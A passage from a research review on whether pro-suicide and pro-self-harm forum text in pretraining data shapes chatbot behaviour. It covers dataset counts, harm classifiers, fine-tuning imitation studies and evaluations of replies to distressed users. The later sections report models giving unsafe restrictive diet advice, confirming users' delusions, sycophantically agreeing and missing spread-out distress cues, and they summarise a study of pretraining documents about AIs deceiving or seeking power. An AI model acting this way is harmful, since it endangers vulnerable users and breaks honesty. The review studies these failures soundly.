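The prompt wrongly flagged seven of the other 479 pages, or about 1.5%. At that rate on ordinary web pages, false alarms alone would exceed the 0.9% reported for Common Crawl. The rate on ordinary pages is probably lower, because Mendu and colleagues drew most of the test pages from about 50,000 that a broader prompt had already flagged as potentially harmful, and such pages are more likely to cause false alarms. But 0.9% could still be a considerable overestimate, and 12 toxic pages are too few to tell.

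They then trained HarmFormer, a much smaller classifier that could filter whole datasets, on about 253,000 pages labelled using the prompt. For toxic self-inflicted harm, its precision and recall are both 0.88. The labels in this test also came from the prompt, so a perfect score would mean that HarmFormer had reproduced all of the prompt's mistakes. The 0.88 therefore doesn't show an improvement on 0.59.

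A fairer test used 1,680 short texts that OpenAI published, covering sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm together. On these texts, HarmFormer had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.64, so more than a third of what it flagged was not toxic. Both tools have been tested only on English text.

### Why the two counts are so far apart

If Mendu and colleagues' sample is representative, 0.4% of C4, or about 1.5 million pages, promotes some form of self-inflicted harm, compared with the equivalent of 13 pages from the pro-suicide site. Most of the difference arises because the larger figure covers all such pages on any site, while the smaller covers one domain. Extreme dieting and suicidal ideation together make up 91% of the toxic cases in this category, and the paper does not separate them. Its example of a toxic page comes from a home-advice website, not a community of any kind.

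Pro-suicide and pro-self-harm communities therefore wrote at least 1 token in 29 million of C4, and probably well under 0.4% of it. Better classifiers would shrink this very wide range only if somebody first defined the narrower category and labelled enough examples of it.

Other counts of harmful text depend just as heavily on the detection tool. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that 0.01% of C4's documents were toxic according to a word list and 5.75% according to a classifier. C4's makers had already removed pages using a list of bad words, so a second list was bound to find little. The classifier labeled each sentence separately, and a document counted as toxic if it contained a single toxic sentence.

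*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every dataset come with a "report card" showing how often harmful phrases occur per million tokens, including a category for suicide and self-harm. This is a good idea, but the phrase list for that category also contains everyday expressions for quitting and a term for crisis lines, so a dataset full of prevention pages would score badly.

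Maini and colleagues also trained a classifier that grades whole documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* applied it to part of Dolma 3, the data behind the open Olmo 3 models. The classifier rated 4.7% of the documents as harmful (3 or higher), including 1.0% as severe. Claude Opus 4.6 regraded 975 of the "severe" documents, confirming only 2.7% as severe and finding 61% benign. Typical mistakes included spam, source code and chemical safety sheets. If the same rate holds for the whole "severe" group, about 0.03% of documents are severe instead of 1%. The audit didn't check documents that the classifier had passed as safe, so it doesn't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed.

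### Indirect routes into the data

Blocking every pro-suicide forum would not keep all of the forums' writing out of pretraining data, because other people quote it. Journalists quote posts when they report on a death, and researchers print examples in their papers. Courts publish messages as evidence, such as the texts in the Carter case. Novels with characters who argue for their own deaths may also teach a model similar rhetoric.

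Datasets contain large amounts of all these kinds of writing. Dodge and colleagues list newspapers, open-access journals and a book-publishing platform among the 25 largest websites in C4. Henderson and colleagues note that some training sets include court opinions and books from file-sharing sites. *Dolma* (2024) documents a three-trillion-token predecessor of Dolma 3 that includes about 40 million academic papers and the English-language books of Project Gutenberg, an archive of public-domain works. Science PDFs alone make up 13.6% of the tokens in Dolma 3, according to *SwaFlow* (2026), whose models were trained on that data.

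Academic papers may contain a lot of sensitive material. *What's In My Big Data?* found that the collection of papers was the most toxic of all the datasets it examined, as measured by a word list, presumably because researchers who write about offensive language have to name it.

However, a model learns to predict quoted text in its surrounding context. In a research paper, a post appears between an introduction and an analysis. A model should be less likely to reproduce the post in a conversation with a distressed person than if it had learned the same words from a forum thread, where they reply to someone in distress. Mendu and colleagues would classify most pages that quote such posts as topical.

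Support forums are a more direct route into pretraining data. Their members write at length about wanting to die, and a few replies will break the rules. A crawler that visits before a moderator removes those replies keeps a copy.

### Reddit and the blocklists

Reddit is the best-documented forum source in open datasets. *Dolma* includes 80 billion tokens of it, a little under 3% of the total, drawn from 378 million posts and comments written between 2005 and March 2023. It excludes 26,123 communities that Reddit had banned or that had a lot of adult content. It also leaves out anything that moderators or authors had deleted, and comments with fewer than three votes or fewer than 500 characters.

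These rules would shape what a model learns from a harmful community that had escaped a ban. The length rule removes a brief message wishing someone peace, but not a long argument or detailed advice. The vote rule favours whatever the community's members approve of.

Dolma also splits threads up, with every post and comment stored as a separate document, because small test models scored better that way. A model trained on this version gets replies without the messages they answer, so it can learn how such replies sound but not which messages tend to prompt them. Knowing what prompts them would matter most in a chat with a distressed user. Ordinary web crawls can still supply whole threads, since a forum page usually shows a post and its replies together.

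More recent open datasets rely less on Reddit. *FlexOlmo* (2025) notes that the Dolma collection is no longer freely available because Reddit changed its policy in 2023. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the seven sources of OLMo 2's main pretraining data, and Reddit is not among them. Reddit is also not a separate source in the main part of Dolma 3, which is 76% Common Crawl. But *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later training stage of 100 billion tokens in which 5.9% of the data is questions and answers that a model generated from Reddit posts. The Common Crawl portion can also contain forum pages, which no table of sources will show.

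OpenWebText, an imitation of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2, consists of pages that Reddit users linked to. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that some of the links came from communities that Reddit had banned or restricted, and that those pages were more likely to be toxic.

Developers also block websites by address, mostly to keep out pornography. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of about 4.6 million banned addresses, roughly 98% of them adult sites. The dataset's developers chose categories likely to contain adult or malicious content, spam or unstructured text, so a pro-suicide forum would be blocked only if someone had put it in one of those categories. Dolma's content filters target hate and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material, and its developers set them permissively to keep enough data.

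### What closed developers leave out

These figures concern datasets that outsiders can download or at least read about. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots generally do not publish their training data or a list of the sites in it. OpenAI disclosed the broad mix for GPT-3, which was 60% filtered Common Crawl, but not the text. Without the text, nobody outside the company can repeat the count of one domain's tokens or check what a self-harm filter removed.

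C4 is a poor guide to what those companies have, because it is a single snapshot from 2019 and Dolma 3's main pretraining mix, at 5.9 trillion tokens, is almost 40 times larger. A bigger and newer collection probably contains more forum text, though forum text could make up a larger or smaller share of it depending on the filters. Even a public dataset may be too large for anyone to inspect fully, as *Dolma* says of its own.

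### From presence to influence

A page's share of a dataset can differ a lot from its share of the text a model trains on. *SwaFlow* reports that training on 2 trillion tokens of Dolma 3 uses only about 32% of its Common Crawl portion, so any one page there has roughly a one-in-three chance of being included. The Olmo developers also repeat documents two to seven times if they consider them high quality.

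Henderson and colleagues note that models tend to reproduce a passage word for word more often when it appears frequently in the training data. A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce verbatim a few thousand tokens that appear only once. It could still learn a way of arguing from them, but it could also learn that from many other places.

Mendu and colleagues tested how models continue web text of this kind. They took 10,376 passages from web pages, cut each off where a harmful continuation seemed most likely, and had six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families continue them. For self-inflicted harm, 14.8% of continuations were toxic when the opening was safe or merely topical, the highest rate of the five harms. The rate was 72% when the opening was already toxic, but this is inflated because the labelling prompt judged the opening and the continuation together.

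This is decent evidence that base models can produce harmful text about self-inflicted harm, even from openings that do not promote it. It is weak evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use, because the cuts were chosen to provoke such text. It also doesn't show where the capacity comes from, since Mendu and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the toxic pages. The category again includes dieting.

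Dodge and colleagues ran into the same problem when they studied ethnic bias. They put 294,000 questions about pairs of ethnic groups to a model trained on C4, and its answers favoured "Jewish" over "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The model's bias matched the bias in the data, which counting pages alone can't show, but they write that they have not shown a causal link. Showing one would require training a model on different data, which researchers have begun to do by filtering harmful text out of pretraining data.

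## What models trained on a community's text reproduce

Language models quite easily learn to write like a community when trained on enough of its posts, and sometimes a short sample in the prompt is enough. Researchers have shown this for far-right forums and for Twitter users who promote eating disorders. Nobody appears to have published a controlled pretraining experiment with pro-suicide or pro-self-harm text, so the evidence comes from other subjects. Much of it comes from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised collection of text.

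### Extremist forums

McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3 could imitate far-right writing without extra training. It needed only a few examples in the prompt, and different examples produced different styles. McGuffie and Newhouse's research centre had previously fine-tuned GPT-2, the model before it, on the manifestos of mass shooters. The fine-tuning took 10 to 12 hours, and the resulting output read like a manifesto whatever the prompt.

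When McGuffie and Newhouse asked GPT-3 about a far-right conspiracy theory, its answers were neutral and mostly accurate. They then repeated their questions after three example questions answered from a believer's point of view. GPT-3's new answers all took that point of view and included believers' claims that weren't in the examples. In another test, the researchers gave GPT-3 part of a thread from a defunct neo-Nazi forum. It continued the thread in the voices of several users, and it could also generate new threads that would have suited the forum.

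The conspiracy questions are the more informative test because only the examples changed. GPT-3 had evidently learned a lot about the community, but it didn't write like a member until it was given three examples. This fits the idea that a prompt works as evidence about its source. But it shows only that GPT-3 can reproduce the rhetoric, since the researchers supplied it in the examples. They took their samples from the first or second attempt, to avoid picking the best ones, and judged them by reading. GPT-3 could also have learned the believers' claims from journalists who wrote about them.

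### A model of one message board

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned a model on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where anonymous users often express racist and misogynist views. On the model's documentation page, *GPT-4chan*, Kilcher explains that he started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it on three and a half years of posts in a single pass. *Automated Trolling* puts the dataset at over 134 million posts.

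Kilcher thought the model captured the board's offensiveness and distrust perfectly, and he used it to run bots that posted there. According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. Users were confused at first, then concluded from the number of posts that a bot was writing them. This is some evidence that the model imitated the board well, but bots can easily go unnoticed on an anonymous board whose users expect bots and bad language. Kilcher also conceded that the bots made somewhat incoherent statements about themselves.

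Fortune (2022) reported Kilcher's claim that training on 4chan had made the model measurably more truthful. The claim rested on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The Gradient points out that GPT-J, GPT-3 and the 4chan model all did worse than random guessing on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. When a model starts below chance, losing some of those misconceptions makes its answers more random and so raises its score. Fine-tuning on random strings might have raised the score even more. A change in score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily reflect what the community believes.

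Kilcher's page suggests a better use of the model, which is to compare how probable a text is under the fine-tuned model and under the original:

log P(text | 4chan model) − log P(text | GPT-J)

A high value means the text is more typical of the board than of GPT-J's training data. Kilcher reports promising first results from using this method to detect toxic text. The same calculation with a model trained on a pro-suicide forum would measure how closely a text resembles the forum's posts, but not whether it derives from them.

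### Eating-disorder communities

A model fine-tuned on raw posts can continue them but is often bad at answering questions. In *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by having GPT-4o read batches of 50 comments from several Reddit communities. GPT-4o wrote questions the communities would answer differently, along with the answer each would give, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 on these pairs. The study covered five political communities and three about diet, one of which discusses eating disorders.

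The fine-tuned models matched the communities' views significantly better than models that were only told to answer as members. But GPT-4o also wrote the test and its answer key, so a model could do well by learning how GPT-4o summarises a community. He et al. had people check the key, which supports the findings about opinions but not conclusions about register, because the models never trained on the members' own sentences.

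Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, trained models on community members' own words. They collected 2.6 million tweets about eating disorders, dieting and body image from 557,000 users, and grouped the users into six communities by who retweeted whom. One community promotes eating disorders, and another attacks it for doing so. For each community, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 on up to 10,000 tweets, pairing each with an instruction such as a request to write a tweet. They mixed in 52,000 general examples so that the models could still follow other instructions.

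Each fine-tuned model then wrote tweets on 27 topics, most of which rarely appeared by name in its training tweets. Chu and colleagues removed any that closely copied a real tweet. For comparison, they gave an ordinary Llama 3 model 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt and asked it to write like a member. They compared the two sets of machine-written tweets with the real ones in several ways:

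- **Origin.** A classifier that identified the community behind real tweets with 74% accuracy scored 0.53 on the fine-tuned models' tweets and 0.40 on the prompted model's. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.
- **Meaning.** A program turned each tweet into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the researchers measured the distance between collections.
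- **Emotion and toxicity.** For most communities, the fine-tuned model's mix of emotions and its toxicity scores were closer to the real ones.
- **Expert judgment.** A person with expertise in eating disorders on social media saw 300 pairs of tweets, one from each method, and chose the fine-tuned model's tweet as the better match in 248.
- **Harm.** Two people with similar expertise labelled 360 real and machine-written tweets.

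The expert's choices are the clearest result, although they come from only one person. The score of 0.53 shows that the imitation was only partial, but part of the drop may come from the topics, since a community about weight-loss drugs seldom discusses anorexia. The harm result is based on too little data to be reliable. The labellers agreed on a harm category for only 41 tweets, about two for each combination of the six communities and three sources.

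The community that opposes promoting eating disorders was the most toxic, presumably because its members write angrily about the other communities. This is further evidence that hostility is a poor marker of harmful rhetoric.

Chu and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models some of the 11 questions from an eating disorder screening questionnaire that clinicians designed for people. The questionnaire covers topics such as weight, eating and worries about body shape. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. They then applied four criteria. One is a numerical score for concern about weight and shape, and the other three are either met or not.

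| Community | Distance from real tweets, prompted model | Distance, fine-tuned model | Concern score | Other risk criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes eating disorders | 1.16 | 0.82 | 45.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Keto and diet | 1.19 | 0.50 | 33.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 0.90 | 1.99 | 16.7 | 1 of 3 |
| Body image | 1.25 | 0.74 | 15.0 | 0 of 3 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 1.11 | 0.82 | 13.3 | 1 of 3 |
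| Opposes promotion of eating disorders | 0.84 | 0.42 | 13.3 | 0 of 3 |

Although the models were trained on tweets, they differed on a questionnaire. They all started from Llama 3 and shared the same general examples, so the differences probably come from the communities' tweets. The problem with the 4chan model's truthfulness score is less serious here, because a general loss of ability would not explain why one community's model scores 45 and its opponents' model scores 13.3.

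The scores are much less certain as evidence about the members. Chu and colleagues considered screening the members impractical and possibly unethical, so there are no human answers to compare the scores with. The ranking agrees with what they saw in the tweets and with what Lerman and colleagues had described earlier. But Lerman and colleagues belong to the same research group and used a nearly identical collection of tweets, so their description is not independent confirmation.

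Chu and colleagues kept original tweets and removed comments from their training data, so their models learned how members write about themselves but had few examples of how members answer someone else. This is a more basic limitation for a chatbot that answers people in distress.

### Why fine-tuning is a poor guide to a trace in pretraining

Tweets from the community that promotes eating disorders made up about one in six of the examples used to fine-tune its model. The one pro-suicide site with a published count in C4 made up about one token in 29 million. If training data work like a mixture of sources, a source's share is roughly its starting weight, w. For the source to reach even odds, the text so far has to be more likely in that source than elsewhere by a factor of

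(1 − w) ÷ w

For a share of one in six, the factor is 5, which a single characteristic phrase could supply. For a share of one in 29 million, it is about 29 million. The comparison is rough because one share is of examples and the other is of tokens, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

A model may also never learn a small source well enough to imitate it. Chu and colleagues trained their models on each tweet three times, at the end of training, and placed the tweet where an assistant's answer would go. In pretraining, a model may train on a forum page once, early on, and then on trillions of other tokens. The page also presents the post as one user's message to another, and nothing links it to an AI assistant.

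Ten thousand tweets are too few to teach a model English, and probably too few to teach it a community's whole outlook, so much of what the fine-tuned model can do must come from pretraining. This is a reason to think the capacity to reproduce the community's rhetoric exists before fine-tuning, but it doesn't show which pretraining text produced that capacity.

Models can also give harmful advice without any community text in their fine-tuning data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes small, ordinary-looking fine-tuning sets that made models more likely to recommend self-harm. Such a recommendation therefore does not prove that a model learned from a forum.

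### What pretraining alone teaches

Models learn to write like forum users without fine-tuning on a particular community. Kang and colleagues took 1,024 conversations from Reddit and others from four more collections, and had models write the next message eight times. They compared seven open base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which they told to simulate the user. The base models predicted human dialogue better, and their messages came closer to the variety of human ones. A base model could adopt a speaker's manner from a few of that speaker's earlier messages.

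These were ordinary conversations, so the result is more about register than about the rhetoric of a harmful group. Kang and colleagues also note that base models sometimes drift off topic and can lose track of a speaker's state of mind over a long conversation. An imitation of a forum member might therefore fade unless the user's messages kept reinforcing it.

To find out what a particular kind of text contributes, researchers have to change the pretraining data and keep everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether stories and articles about AIs that deceive people or seek power make a model behave that way. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

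The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained the last two on the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. These documents imitated news articles, research papers, science fiction and other genres. The researchers then gave each model the role of an AI assistant, described situations to it, and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad one.

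| Pretraining data | Questions whose scenarios the added documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

This is strong evidence that about 1% of the data can change how a model expects an assistant to act. The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Adding the bad examples moved the model only from 45% to 51%, which is what a model choosing at random would score, and made no difference on questions the documents did not cover. Each condition had a single training run, so the smaller differences could partly be chance.

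Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, first on example conversations and then with preference training. When a system prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. They take this idea from Li and colleagues, who added 4chan text to pretraining. However, adding the bad examples only near the end of pretraining could cause an increase in bad choices that persisted after post-training.

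*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested a different kind of text, first-person comments that a model wrote on about 10% of the pretraining documents in line with a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. A special marker preceded each comment, and the same marker later introduced the assistant's turns in conversation.

In models with 3 billion parameters, adding comments throughout pretraining led the assistant to follow the written values more closely and to make safer choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Adding the comments only in the last stage did not improve those choices, but it did make the assistant harder to trick into harmful answers. Tice and colleagues found that adding text late gave most of the benefit. The two studies' results on timing differ somewhat, possibly because they used different texts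 and different tests.

Both studies used text that was linked to the assistant. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* were about AIs, and the comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* carried the assistant's marker. When the post-training examples did not match the voice of the comments, the benefits shrank. Posts from a pro-suicide forum have no such link, and no developer would deliberately create one, so these results probably overstate how much the same amount of forum text would affect an assistant. A 1% share is also about 290,000 times the pro-suicide site's share of C4.

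News reports about chatbots that encouraged suicide may be closer to what Tice and colleagues tested. These reports describe an AI assistant talking to a distressed person, and a model could learn from them how assistants behave. Nobody appears to have tested this, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a hint that descriptions can affect speech. They obtained a direction for malice by having a base model describe an evil character. Adding that direction raised the model's malice score by 11.2 points in descriptions and 21.5 points in dialogue. However, the effect varied widely between outputs, and the experiment did not change the training data.

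### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of pro-suicide forum text, including none, give them the same post-training, and compare their replies to messages from people in distress. When Mendu and colleagues published their counts of harmful web pages, they planned a related comparison of models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, but it would cover many harms together. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also pools all harmful documents, which make up 5.5% of its tokens, without separating out self-harm.

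Computing time is one obstacle, since each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A shorter experiment could add the forum text to an existing base model during a brief final stage of training, as Tice and colleagues did with 500 million tokens of their documents. But half of the text in that stage was new material, which is closer to fine-tuning than to a few thousand tokens scattered through a web crawl. A positive result would show that concentrated forum text can affect an assistant, but a negative result would be more informative. If even concentrated text did not change the models' replies, a trace amount would be unlikely to do so.

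## How distress in a prompt changes a model's reply

Several groups have measured how assistants reply to users who seem vulnerable, and some of the replies are harmful. There are at least three possible reasons, only one of which involves forums.

### Recall, sycophancy and counselling style

The first possible reason is recall. During pretraining, the model learned how members of pro-suicide or pro-self-harm communities answer one another, and something in the conversation makes that kind of answer more probable. If so, the reply should contain features of those communities that the user never introduced, such as a claim that suicide is a right or a dismissal of professional help. If the reply depends on which source in the training data the conversation resembles, distress alone should have little effect, because it is just as typical of support forums.

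A sycophantic model instead repeats the user's own arguments. It agrees when a user writes that treatment is pointless, and also when the same user writes that they want to recover. Someone who writes like a forum member could therefore get a reply that resembles a forum post.

Developers also train assistants to be warm with people in distress, for example by naming the feeling, saying that it makes sense and offering to listen. This can harm users if the model keeps comforting them but never asks whether they are in danger or suggests other help. Such a reply would be warm whatever the user claimed, and would contain none of the arguments made on pro-suicide or pro-self-harm forums.

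| Explanation | Source of the harmful part | What the reply should contain | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Community text in pretraining | Forum arguments or advice that the user did not bring up | The features appear only after the user has used them |
| Sycophancy | The user's own messages | The user's claims, repeated or strengthened | The reply's position stays the same when the user's changes |
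| Counselling style | Post-training for warmth | Comfort and validation, with no challenge or referral | The reply argues for death or gives practical help |

These explanations overlap. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) points out that a model can endorse a user's interpretation of events in the same warm language it would use to validate their feelings, so tone alone doesn't distinguish the two. Sycophancy also isn't limited to post-training, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a usable direction for it very early in pretraining. None of the experiments below scored replies for the features of pro-suicide forums, so they provide only indirect evidence for or against recall.

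### Requests about food

For *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) wrote 11,712 prompts about food, each with a context and a request. The context might be an ordinary wish to eat well, a disclosed eating disorder, or a misleading claim, such as that a specialist had approved the request. The request might be for general information, permission to eat something, or a severely restrictive meal plan. Each part counts as neutral or risky, which gives four combinations. The prompts also vary the person's gender, the name of the disorder and the wording.

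The researchers gave the prompts to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A co-author who is a clinician specialising in eating disorders rated 268 of the replies. The table shows how many of the replies that gave advice were unsafe.

| Context and request | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral context, neutral request | 4.3% | 31.8% | 30.4% |
| Neutral context, risky request | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
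| Risky context, neutral request | 91.3% | gave no advice | 66.7% |
| Risky context, risky request | 68.2% | 0% | 90.0% |

Pucci and colleagues summarise this as a rise from up to about 30% of replies in neutral conditions to 68.2% in risky ones, but the two figures come from different models. The 30% is for Gemma and Llama, while the 68.2% is 15 of 22 replies from Qwen, up from 4.3% in neutral conditions. Gemma's replies became safer in risky contexts, mostly because it refused.

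The second row is the most informative because the user discloses no illness and just asks for a severe diet. Each model gave 15 unsafe replies out of 21. Across all three models, changing only the request raised the number of unsafe replies from 15 of 69 to 45 of 63. The models failed to turn down a bad request, and the user's state of mind isn't needed to explain that failure.

The scores in the third row could be worse even if disclosing anorexia didn't change the model's replies. Ordinary diet advice can be harmless for most people and dangerous for someone with anorexia, so a model that gives everyone the same advice will score worse when the user mentions anorexia. The prompts also disclose a diagnosis more often than they express distress, so they are an imperfect test of emotional prompting.

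The study's two measures of refusal also give conflicting results. A rule-based program sorted all the replies and classed 69.5% of Qwen's replies to the riskiest prompts as total refusals. But in the clinician's sample, all 22 of Qwen's replies to such prompts gave advice. Either the sample contains far too many replies with advice, or the program often mistakes advice for refusal. The percentages in the table are therefore a rough guide at best.

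### What the word lists count

Pucci and colleagues also searched the replies for "food noise", a clinical term for persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. They use it more loosely, for language that might feed such thoughts. Their word lists have seven categories:

- terms from diet culture
- language about restriction
- calories and quantities
- common "healthy" foods
- cooking methods
- the timing of meals
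- ways to feel full

For each reply, they recorded whether it contained a word from each category and what share of its tokens matched.

Sensible advice from a dietitian would match several of these lists. Matches were most common when both context and request were neutral, and mostly became rarer as the prompts became riskier, partly because refusals are unlikely to mention food. Still, if mentioning an eating disorder made a model draw on the language of communities that promote them, this language should be more common after a disclosure, at least in replies that gave advice. Diet-culture terms and restrictive advice made up most of the remaining matches in Gemma's replies to risky prompts, but the total had fallen considerably.

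Pucci and colleagues write that web-scale training data may include communities that encourage disordered eating and that models may reproduce what they learn there. This link is an assumption, because they did not examine any training data or compare the replies with posts from those communities. They built the word lists by reading model outputs and then adding terms from other sources, so a high score means that a reply resembles other model replies about food at least as much as it resembles forum posts. Magazines, recipe sites and fitness blogs use the same vocabulary and are far more plentiful than these forums.

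Some of the more detailed results are more consistent with sycophancy. When a prompt mentioned calories, the reply contained much more language about numbers and restriction. When the user claimed professional authority, Qwen complied considerably more often. Users also seemed to get less protection when they used less familiar names for eating disorders, which suggests that safety training had taught the models to react to particular words.

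All three models date from 2024 and were small even then. The results are a reason for caution about small open models that people run themselves, but they are weak evidence about the assistants most people use in late 2026.

### When warmth turns into agreement

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether a warmer style changes what a model agrees with. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and rewrote each reply to sound warmer while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs and tested the models on questions with known answers about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

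On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. When the user expressed sadness, it was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the same questions without personal context. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

Two checks make this strong evidence that the warm style caused the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. The warm models also refused openly harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who tested only for refusals would have missed the change.

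In the experiment, training for the counselling style increased sycophancy, even without forum text. But the questions were about facts, and a model that agrees with a sad user about a capital city may not agree with them that their life is worthless.

*Position* (2026), an essay that calls for models optimised for users' well-being, suggests how ordinary post-training could have the same effect. If the people who compare answers reward affirmation, the model learns to treat empathy and endorsement as the same thing. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, fits this account. It found the most severe sycophancy in replies to the two kinds of prompt in which users sought personal validation, and 18.8% of all replies passed its overall verdict despite a high sycophancy score.

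### Distress with and without a delusion

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether distress itself worsens a model's replies. The study simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each, with a language model playing the user. The 30 invented users were based on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Each user became more distressed as the conversation went on, and in the last four turns expressed thoughts of suicide, self-harm or harming others.

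Every user appeared in two equally distressed versions, one of which also held a delusion, such as that the chatbot was sentient or that they had a divine mission. A difference between the replies to the two versions should therefore come from the delusion. Another model scored the replies, and its safety scores agreed well with human annotators' scores.

Of the six chatbots, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The delusion also made some models less likely to suggest that the user seek help. During the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B suggested professional or social support at least once in 66% of the conversations with distress alone, but in only 22% of those with a delusion. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%.

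When Aquilina and colleagues asked these models to rate the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in nearly all of the last four turns, with or without a delusion. They could detect the distress and still follow the user's account of what it meant.

Aquilina and colleagues then looked at runs of consecutive turns in which a model accepted the user's premises. Longer runs were associated with fewer suggestions of help in conversations with a delusion (r = −0.44), but slightly more in those with distress alone (r = +0.26). Longer runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer suggestions in both. Accepting premises therefore explains why delusions make replies worse, but when a user is distressed and has no delusion, the validating style is the more likely cause. Between 28% and 38% of the open models' validating turns in distress-only conversations also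 enabled harm, which includes failing to address it, or confirmed a false belief.

These are correlations, and the simulated user reacted to each reply, so changes in the user may partly explain a run of agreement. But the contrast between the paired conversations is hard to explain by recall, because the users supplied the delusions, which were about gods and sentient machines.

If a user repeated a pro-suicide forum's arguments, a sycophantic model might accept them as readily as it accepted the delusions. Or safety training might cover suicide better than delusions about divine missions. The experiment doesn't show which is true.

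### Echoing the user's words

Models copy how users write as well as what they claim. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For a word or class of words t, the measure is

P(reply contains t | user's message contains t) − P(reply contains t)

A value of zero means the user's choice of word makes no difference. For 100 common English nouns, the average was 0.442 for ChatGPT's replies to users and 0.141 for users' replies to ChatGPT. In two collections of conversations between people, the average was between 0.10 and 0.13. ChatGPT also matched users' function words, such as pronouns and negations, about twice as strongly as users matched ChatGPT's.

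Some of this is unavoidable, because an assistant has to mention the things its task is about. But the pattern held in all eight languages, and the function words are harder to explain that way.

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which 16 models took over one side of existing dialogues. The models generally adapted to the style of the previous turn, often more than the human speakers had. Base models mostly adapted more than their instruction-tuned versions, although the instruction-tuned versions repeated more proper nouns.

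Because a model can copy wording from the prompt, a reply's resemblance to a forum is even weaker evidence of recall. If a user refers to their own death with a community's gentle expression for it and the reply uses the same expression, the model may have learned it from a forum or copied it from the user's message. Only features that appear nowhere earlier in the conversation should count as evidence of recall. A base model's fluent imitation of a forum in answer to forum-like text is also partly ordinary copying.

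Blevins found no consistent change in matching from turn to turn. But even at a constant rate of matching, the user's vocabulary can accumulate over a long conversation.

### The same cues, together or spread out

People often reveal distress a little at a time. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what difference this makes, using two versions of a scripted 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks such as cooking and answering a friend. In both, the user gives five cues that together suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One version puts all five in the last message, and the other spreads them over the conversation. Three mental health support workers decided what an acceptable reply would be in each of nine scenarios, from mentioning a source of support to putting the task aside.

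Across more than 7,400 conversations, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard 26% to 59% of the time when the cues appeared together, but only 3% to 6% of the time when the cues were spread out. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 fell much less, from 68–97% to 59–87%.

These are current models, and four of them show a very large drop in noticing and responding to distress. Peart and colleagues did not test whether the replies encouraged anything harmful, and a cheerful reply suggesting a recipe would count as a failure. None of the three explanations fits this very well. A model could focus on the task and overlook the person's distress without having learned from forum text or tending to please the user.

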